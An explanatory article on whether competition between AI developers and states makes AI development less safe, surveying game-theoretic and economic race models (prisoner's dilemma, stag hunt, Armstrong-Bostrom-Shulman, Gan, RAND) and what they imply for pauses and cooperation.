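# Does competition make AI development less safe, and is it an arms race?

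## What is the racing argument, and where did it come from?

The racing argument is the claim that competition leads AI developers to accept more risk than they would without rivals. People who work on AI safety apply it to frontier developers (companies that build models at or near the highest capability yet reached) and to governments that want their own country to lead. Most of them have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them, because an accident with either could harm people well beyond the developer and its customers. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) explains as slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions have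 time to catch up. If the racing argument is right, a company that wants to slow down will find it hard to do so while its rivals carry on.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Arriving first is valuable.
2. Safety work costs time or money.
3. A disaster harms others as well as the developer that caused it.
4. No developer can bind its rivals to be careful.
5. So each developer takes more risk than all of them would choose together.

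In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) give ordinary business reasons for companies to want to be first. The leader can patent its methods or keep them secret, win customers who would then find it hard to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals. They concede that being first often doesn't bring these advantages. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until regulations are clearer, and some business scholars think the advantages of coming later usually outweigh those of being first. Their analysis therefore covers only the more pessimistic cases, where the first mover has at least a moderate advantage. The reasoning still applies if the race has no finish line, because a company that only wants to stay ahead has the same reason to hurry as long as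 the gap is small.

For states, the prize could be much larger. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) considered an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design their own successors and progress speeds up enormously. A country that entered this phase a few months early might end up many technological generations ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm nuclear-armed rivals safely. A lead that lets its holder dominate all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

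The premise that safety work holds a company back is easier to believe, since testing takes staff and time, and the company may have to delay a release or drop a lucrative product. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives two starker examples: a safety mechanism that takes six more months to build and test once the rest of the system works, and a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The premise can hold even if safety work also improves the product, as long as the same money would buy more speed if spent on something else, as Askell and colleagues point out.

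Economists call harm to others an externality. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 Volkswagen recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Drivers who worry about their brakes can buy another make of car, but faulty brakes also endanger pedestrians, who aren't the company's customers. The equivalent in AI is the hazard externality, the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. A company with no rivals would ignore it too, so this premise alone doesn't show that competition makes anything worse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) therefore treats the externality, the contest for first place, and developers' discounting of the future separately.

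Shulman and Armstrong thought that AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons. A bomb programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout a country. Punishment might also come too late, because a state that cheated successfully could be strong enough to withstand it.

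The argument concludes that there is more risk, which is a weaker claim than that developers will abandon safety. *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 reading-group guide to part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), explains that a developer that spends nothing on safety is racing to take over a worthless world, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better one.

### Three claims that people run together

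Discussions of an AI race usually include three claims: competition lowers safety, no developer can slow down alone, and a careful developer should therefore race. People easily move from one claim to the next, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This supports the descriptive claim, at least for people playing a game. It doesn't show whether a real company in second place could have chosen otherwise, or whether a careful company should have entered the race.

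In a 2017 paper, Bostrom wrote that in a tight race it could be impossible for the leader to pause "without abandoning its lead to a competitor", and that if there are many competitors, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. This claim of helplessness depends on the race being tight. A developer with a big lead can give up some of it to improve safety. Competition could therefore be lowering safety across the industry even though the leading company is able to slow down. A developer that can't slow down alone may also be able to do so together with others.

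The recommendation to race needs further premises. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about their expectations, described it in Time in 2023 as the worry that if "we" don't sprint, someone less responsible will. Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person reasons that running is dangerous, but that Bob might run, and would run less carefully. This reasoning works only if that person really is more careful than Bob, and if Bob doesn't speed up when he sees someone else run. The descriptive claim that rivals take more risk when the competition gets closer gives some reason to doubt the second premise.

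### Companies, states and armed forces

Companies and states also compete under different conditions. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff under governments that can fine them or ban a product, while states have no comparable authority above them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, puts both kinds of competition under "competitive dynamics", which it defines as AI developers or "state-like actors" rapidly developing and deploying AI for strategic or economic advantage. Grouping them is reasonable in a list of risks but less helpful for deciding what to do, because a safety law might solve the problem among companies in one country without changing the rivalry between countries.

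Shulman and Armstrong worried mainly about a state racing towards an intelligence explosion, rather than about the use of AI in war. A country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones, so drones don't do much to upset the balance between leading powers. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) thought a race to build military robots was already under way to some degree. The same paper expected governments to take over the most advanced private projects eventually, turning a rivalry between companies into one between states. Tomasik was not sure this would be worse, because a race among governments might be preferable to one among a dozen private developers who could hardly coordinate.

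### Two games

Much of the literature uses game theory to state the argument. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that developers A and B must each be careful or fast. In the tables below the numbers are illustrative, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

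| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by being fast and 3 by being careful. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same goes for B. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to be fast, which gives each of them 1, though each would get 3 if both were careful.

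The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A is fast | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to be careful if B is careful and fast if B is fast. The game has two equilibria, a good one where both are careful and a bad one where both are fast. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

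Askell and colleagues give a condition that makes this exact. Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will be careful. Write a for A's payoff when both are careful, b when only A is careful, c when only B is careful, and d when both are fast. Then A should be careful if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

With the payoffs in the stag hunt, this condition becomes p > 2/3, so A should be careful if it is more than two-thirds confident that B will be. With the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, it becomes 3p > 3p + 1, which is never true, so no amount of trust in B can give A a reason to be careful unless the payoffs change.

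The same inequality shows the five things that Askell and colleagues say make cooperation more likely: more trust (a higher p), a better result when everyone is careful (a higher a), a smaller loss from being careful alone (a higher b), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower c), and a worse result when everyone rushes (a lower d). For instance, if being careful alone were worth 1 instead of 0 in the stag hunt, A would need to be only a little over 50% confident that B would be careful. Repetition also helps, because a player who expects to meet the same rival again has reason to protect its reputation and avoid retaliation. "Cooperating" here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, so the companies can still compete over everything else.

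The racing argument depends heavily on which payoff table fits AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a contest between states for superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that racing and pacing can both be equilibria for two companies facing an intermediate level of danger.

### From arms control to product safety

The economics behind the racing argument predates the worry about AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* traces today's economic models to work by Loury in 1979 and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980 on patent races, in which firms spend heavily to be the first to an invention.

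The claim that competition makes it futile to try to slow AI development seems to have appeared early in writing about advanced AI, as an objection to regulation. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) described an existing dispute. Several authors wanted regulation to slow the field down and allow more time for safety. Enthusiasts for rapid progress replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how far that comparison holds. A year later the philosopher David Chalmers reported a conversation with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, which Tomasik quotes. They agreed that the US government would not try to prevent advanced AI because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first, which is already very close to arguing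 that the US should race.

In a 2011 paper, Shulman and Armstrong used the objection to explain the danger. An accident would threaten everyone, but the benefits of being first would go to one party, so they saw a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has reason not to. They thought history offered little guidance on how leaders would behave. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, considered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between a decisive weapon and a serious risk of catastrophe.

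The formal model came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams that each cut their precautions a little in response to the others' cuts until they reach a Nash equilibrium, "possibly one of very high danger". The paper calls this a race to the bottom and finds that hostility between the teams makes it worse, and that adding more teams does too in most cases. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a much wider readership and proposed collaboration between projects as the remedy.

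Miles Brundage doubted early on that the model fitted reality. In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, he suggested that safety and capability might go together in practice, and that if consumers reward ethical companies, the better AI firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest. One reader replied that this was beside the point because effort should go to the cases where incentives don't help. This is a fair point about where to direct effort, but it doesn't address how common those cases are.

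The 2019 paper that Brundage wrote with Amanda Askell and Gillian Hadfield takes up that question. OpenAI, where all three then worked, announced it with a warning that competitive pressures could lead companies to under-invest in safety. The paper starts from the premise that companies in most industries have good reasons to make safe products. Markets reward safety when a company knows how dangerous its product is, customers can find this out too (before they buy, or by seeing what happens to others), and customers prefer safer products and buy accordingly. Companies also have more reason to make safe products if they expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time. Liability law and regulation are meant to cover cases where these conditions fail, including harm to bystanders.

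Drug companies also gain by being early to market, but the paper argues that they don't race to the bottom because regulation, lawsuits and customers have together raised the minimum level of safety to one that most people find acceptable. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine or damages that took 2 from the payoff of any developer that goes fast would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

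Askell and colleagues thought AI met these conditions less well than established industries do. Neural networks are hard to interpret, so customers, regulators and even developers may not know how risky a system is. Much of the harm could fall on third parties, or be too large for any company to pay for. Companies can move to another country to escape a strict law. If progress came in a sudden leap, the market and the courts would react too late.

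They left open whether competition in AI would produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad it would be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) is just as cautious, noting that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all alter the outcome. Industries have sometimes tried to solve such problems themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's scheme. Askell and colleagues suggest this is because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties, while Responsible Care has no such agreement.

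## How would competition lower safety, and by how much?

A two-by-two table can show that developers have reason to hurry, but not how much safety they would give up, because it gives them only two choices, careful or fast. To estimate the loss, theorists use models in which each developer chooses how careful to be, then calculate how careful each would end up being. The results depend on inputs that nobody has measured, so the models are mostly useful for identifying which features of a race make it more dangerous.

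### A race with one winner

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

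A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if μ = 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by taking no precautions. If μ = 10, dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

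Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be. Since all the teams are in the same position, we can look for an equilibrium where they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε:

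- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains ε·se/μ.
- With probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

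With enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 1/2, and the probability of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the probability rises to 80%. Extra teams increase the danger because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often. Halving the enmity to 0.5 reduces the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams, and from 50% to zero for two.

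A team with no rivals would choose full safety (s = 1), since it would win anyway. All the danger in the model therefore comes from competition, but only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that enough care removes all risk and that a lone developer has no other reason to hurry.

### What rivals know about each other

One might expect rivals to behave more sensibly if they knew where they stood. In this model, knowledge makes things worse.

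If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a strong team can be careful because it expects to win, while a weak team can win only by taking risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is c/2. If μ = 2, the winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3. If the same two teams had no information about capabilities, they would take no risk, because μ = en.

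If everyone's capability is public, the leader's choice of safety level, s, depends on its margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake, the runner-up must be less safe than the leader by at least Δ. Its expected payoff is then at most s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake (again up to 1). The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its margin shrinks, and almost none when it is barely ahead. Averaging over all possible margins for two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2, gives a probability of disaster of 5/12.

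The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, where enmity is low and risk-taking counts for a lot, public information is better than private information, but ignorance is still better than both.

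More teams can also lower the risk. With private information, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak. But the risk is small even with two teams, so this isn't much of an argument for having more competitors.

All of this assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model for the case of two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

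exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the winner is a coin toss, and as m grows the result approaches the original model. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning.

More decisive races, in which a small lead is more likely to settle the outcome, are usually more dangerous because states will sacrifice more safety for that lead. Decisiveness also affects whether public information makes a race safer. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m, their measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States race less intensely when they learn that a rival is far ahead or behind, and more intensely when they learn that it is close. The second effect dominates only if small leads nearly decide the outcome.

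They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. As the estimates improved, the Americans became secretive and spent heavily to move faster. This fits the model, but the Second World War started in the same period and could explain the change on its own.

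A larger lead doesn't always lower the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford in which a larger lead lowers the risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high.

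*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) gives a more practical example of harmful information. A developer tests its AI and finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. Such evidence is more common in advanced projects, so if the developer publishes it, rivals also learn something about the developer's progress. Suppose that 30% of tests find danger, and that the developer has passed an important milestone in 80% of those cases and in 40% of the others. A rival would put the chance that the developer has passed the milestone at 52% before the warning and 80% after it. If the rival thinks it can still catch up, the warning gives it a reason to speed up.

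### Racing for something with negative expected value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, more of the total goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

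Their more surprising result is that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Below that number, a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Wioletta Dziuda explained why firms would still race in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

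This can be rational, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, that a disaster is worth −200 to every firm, and that the chance of disaster is 40%. The winner can expect 60 − 80 = −20, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while a rival carries on can expect −80. If staying in gives it an even chance of winning, it can expect 30 − 80 = −50, which is better than dropping out.

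The reasoning depends on how much one firm affects the risk. In this example, if dropping out reduced the chance of disaster from 40% to below 25%, the firm would do better to leave. A reduction that large is more likely in a small market, where one departure changes the race a lot, than in a crowded one.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different kind of model, in which firms decide when to invest and deploy. It describes a "suicide region" where competition pushes firms to do both as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. In the model, a bigger shared catastrophe doesn't necessarily make any firm hold back. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability could deter unsafe deployment.

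Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Restricting access to computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI down, could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms.

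### Separating the prize from the shared danger

A developer in these models goes too fast because it wants the prize for coming first and because it ignores the danger its speed creates for others (the hazard externality). Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to measure the two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In this model, three developers go through a dangerous period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Developers that go slower know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability, but they also spend more months with dangerous systems in use. A catastrophe at any developer makes all three lose everything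 they have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize. A one-year head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival by 2.5.

Gan then asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it. Let N be the number of developers, r the monthly rate at which they discount the future, π the prize's share of the industry's final value, and κ the sensitivity of the prize to arrival dates. If one rule binds everybody, delay doesn't change who wins, so the industry should accept an extra month whenever it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by more than r. A developer acting alone also gives up some of its chance of the prize, and it counts only 1/N of the danger it removes. It accepts the month only if the hazard falls by more than

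Nr + κπ(N − 1).

With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The threshold under a common rule is 0.25%, which is 33 times lower.

In this calibration, the racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 5.8%. But it cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, and progress continues only because total computing power doubles every six months. If the rule can delay the end of the period by at most a year, the lowest achievable chance of catastrophe is 47%, with a period of 30 months. This limited delay is probably a better guide to what a real agreement could achieve.

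How much of the difference comes from the contest for the prize? The answer depends on which cause Gan removes first, and on how dangerous full-speed development is in the first place:

| | Assumed risk of 75% | Assumed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
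| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

The order in which the causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to the prize. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, and removing the externality alone lowers it to 33%. Since either change removes most of the danger, there is no single correct way to attribute the risk to each cause.

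The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume development at full speed. If the assumed risk is below about 12%, the calibration fails, because impatience and the externality would make developers go faster than the assumed speed even without a contest for first place.

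The main weakness is the assumed speed. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore can't show that real companies race at this speed, or that competition is the reason. It does show that if companies go this fast despite a danger this large, impatience and the externality are much too weak to explain it. In the model, only the prize can make up the missing 7.5% a month, but real companies might believe that the danger is smaller.

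Delay also helps only if safety research progresses in the meantime. Otherwise, a slower pace would just prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

The number of developers also has a large effect here. The risk of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, when developers spend as much on research as the model allows. Gan assumes that each newcomer has its own computing power, rather than a share of a fixed amount, but that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own danger instead, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises with each addition up to five. An increase in danger with more competitors is therefore one of the more robust predictions in this literature. The main exception is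 the private-information case in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

### One careful developer, and open publication

Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule. The other two reduce their research from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This 18-point fall is considerable, and is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. But the developer that slows gives up nearly all its chance of winning the prize.

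Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that a credible commitment by one firm to move more cautiously would slow its competitors. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a little restraint by slowing down slightly if the prize is large compared with what every surviving developer keeps, and by speeding up if it is comparatively small. The main calibration lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a little restraint doesn't change rivals' speed. By the same reasoning, Gan expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a September 2026 voluntary agreement on safety audits, will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

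Open publication does much better in the model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance the whole industry, increasing the danger and bringing forward the rewards for everyone in the same proportion. This would remove the externality, so developers would slow to the pace of the common rule even without the rule.

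This is compatible with the result that public information makes races more dangerous, because the two models make different things public. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams learn how capable their rivals are, so a close second knows it could win by cutting corners. In Gan's model, teams acquire their rivals' capabilities. Real publication would fall between the two, because companies publish late and keep some findings back, and each practice restores part of the advantage of being ahead. Gan's analysis leaves out foreign rivals, who could also read the findings.

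### One winner, a fixed trade-off and a single choice

The models share some simplifications, and relaxing them doesn't always reduce the danger.

Development could be safer or less safe if the race has more than one winner. If customers can easily switch to a later product, coming first is worth less. Gan finds that halving how much the prize depends on arrival dates lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. But a race with several survivors may have several projects that can go wrong. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both states become less careful when the loser's safety affects the outcome as well as the winner's, because each bears the burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. They choose half as much safety when both states' safety counts equally as when only the winner's counts, if enmity is at its maximum, neither state knows its capability and both are already taking some risk.

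The models also assume a fixed rate at which a developer can trade safety for speed. Safety research is supposed to improve that rate. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competition can cancel the whole benefit. A breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, and companies respond by pushing performance further until the risk is back where it started. Economists call this risk compensation. The exception is companies that already run their systems at the highest performance they can practically reach. They gain nothing by taking more risk, so better safety methods do reduce the danger. A small safety advance may therefore help most when companies were not trying to be safe.

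Gan finds that developers offset less of the safety gain by racing faster. Making safety research 25% more productive lowers the risk from 75% to 63% if developers don't change their behaviour. If they do, research rises from 50% to 61% of computing power and the risk falls only to 66%. For a range of larger improvements, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain. Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk to 53.6%. With a common rule on speed, the same requirement lowers it to 4.1%. In these models, safety research and limits on speed work best together.

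Finally, developers in most of these models choose only once. The teams in the 2013 model set one safety level, and Gan's developers keep the same research share for the whole period. Real companies watch each other and can change course every few months, which could help them cooperate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms choose their speed continuously, and two equally advanced firms can both pause if their capabilities are not too far beyond what safety research can handle.

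### When safety makes the product better

Everything so far assumes that spending on safety brings in no customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains why that might be roughly right for AI. The market has high fixed costs, low costs for each extra user, and products that become more valuable as more people use them, and markets like this tend to discourage spending on safety. The report adds that releasing risky models could damage a company's reputation and its users' trust, which gives companies a longer-term reason to invest in safety. In January 2025, it noted that there were no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

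*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a case where safety is profitable. One provider sells access to a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for further safety training, which makes such accidents rarer.

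In Tsoy's model, competition usually makes agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals. For five agencies selling moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale of similarity from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that lower accident costs are worth 2.3 times as much to a single agency as to the industry. In Gan's model, developers also try to take the prize from one another, but they win it by being fast. Whether competition helps or harms safety depends largely on whether customers reward safety or speed, and on whether they can tell how safe a product is.

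Even in this more favorable market, competition weakens the incentive to invest in safety, because adding firms reduces each firm's profits. The provider may also spend too little on safety, because it has to bargain over fees and can't charge its customers for the full benefit of a safer model. Since the provider resembles a frontier developer, this possibility weakens the case for relying on the market to make AI safe. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show how rivalry between frontier developers would affect safety. It covers toxic output, bad advice and similar errors, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

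## When is racing the rational choice?

Most of the models above assume a race and predict how careful the racers would be. But a developer or a government could decline to race. Whether that is rational depends on how dangerous it thinks the technology is, what it expects its rival to do, and how much of the rival's work it can see.

### Build or pause

People who think a treaty on superintelligence is hopeless often argue that each side would gain by building it whatever the other side did, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, tests this argument with a game in which two sides each choose to build superintelligence or to pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. The first side to build it gains W at the other's expense if it keeps control, but with probability p it loses control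 and both sides get D, a negative number. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

A's expected payoffs are then:

- Both pause: 0
- A builds and B pauses: (1 − p)W + pD
- A pauses and B builds: −(1 − p)W + pD
- Both build: pD, because A is as likely to gain W as to lose it

If B pauses, A gains by building only if (1 − p)W + pD is above 0. Writing |D| for the size of D without its minus sign, this means

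p < W/(W + |D|).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this value and becomes a stag hunt above it, because A would then rather pause if B pauses. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is p = 50%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that building AI and using it are the same act, so the deterrence that works for nuclear weapons would fail unless the chance of doom was well above 50%. In this game, Ash's figure is right only for someone who values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the threshold applies when the rival isn't building.

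That harm does matter if the rival is building. Take p = 20%, W = 1 and D = −9:

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If B builds, A gets −1.8 by building too and −2.6 by pausing. Pausing would give up A's chance of winning without preventing a catastrophe, since B's AI could still cause one. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any p below 1. The problem with a treaty is then assurance. Each side wants to comply if the other does, but needs good reason to believe that the other will.

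How much assurance is enough? Applying the condition that Askell and colleagues give for cooperation, A should pause if the probability that B will pause is above

(1 − p)W/(p|D|).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, A needs to be 90% confident that B won't race when p is 11%, 44% confident when p is 20%, and only 11% confident when p is 50%. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, rather than equally bad, the confidence needed when p is 20% would rise from 44% to 62%. Fear of losing therefore makes cooperation harder to reach, but it can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

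Katzke and Futerman derive their trust dilemma from two beliefs that might lead the US to race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that these beliefs also imply a risk of great-power war, because a state that expected to lose everything might attack first. Including that risk among the harms of building would make restraint stable at a lower value of p.

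Some developers talk as if they were in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked if he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep such a promise without enforcement, though it is easy to make one in public.

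### Why the RAND model has a different title

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, written for the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose a baseline path to AGI or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives V₁ and the other receives V₂. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

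Suppose the rival stays on the baseline path. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) > c.

If c is larger than this, each country prefers the baseline path as long as the other takes it, and the game becomes a coordination game with the same two equilibria as a stag hunt. So this model, like the essay's, contains both games, and which one the countries face depends on the size of the danger.

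Restraint means different things in these models. Abraham and colleagues include no option to pause. They assume that AGI is certain to be built and that the baseline path carries none of the catastrophic cost. If both countries hold back, each still has an even chance of the prize, and accelerating merely improves a country's odds. In the essay's game, restraint means nobody gets the prize, so breaking an agreement is more tempting.

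This makes the RAND model more favourable to restraint than its title suggests. Suppose x is 0.25 and V₁ − V₂ is 2, the gap between winning and losing in the essay's game when W = 1. The RAND game is then a prisoner's dilemma only if c is below 0.5. The essay's game, with a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, remains a prisoner's dilemma until the expected harm from a catastrophe, p|D|, reaches 0.9. But the RAND model assumes the baseline path is safe, so it can't help a government that thinks even careful development is too dangerous.

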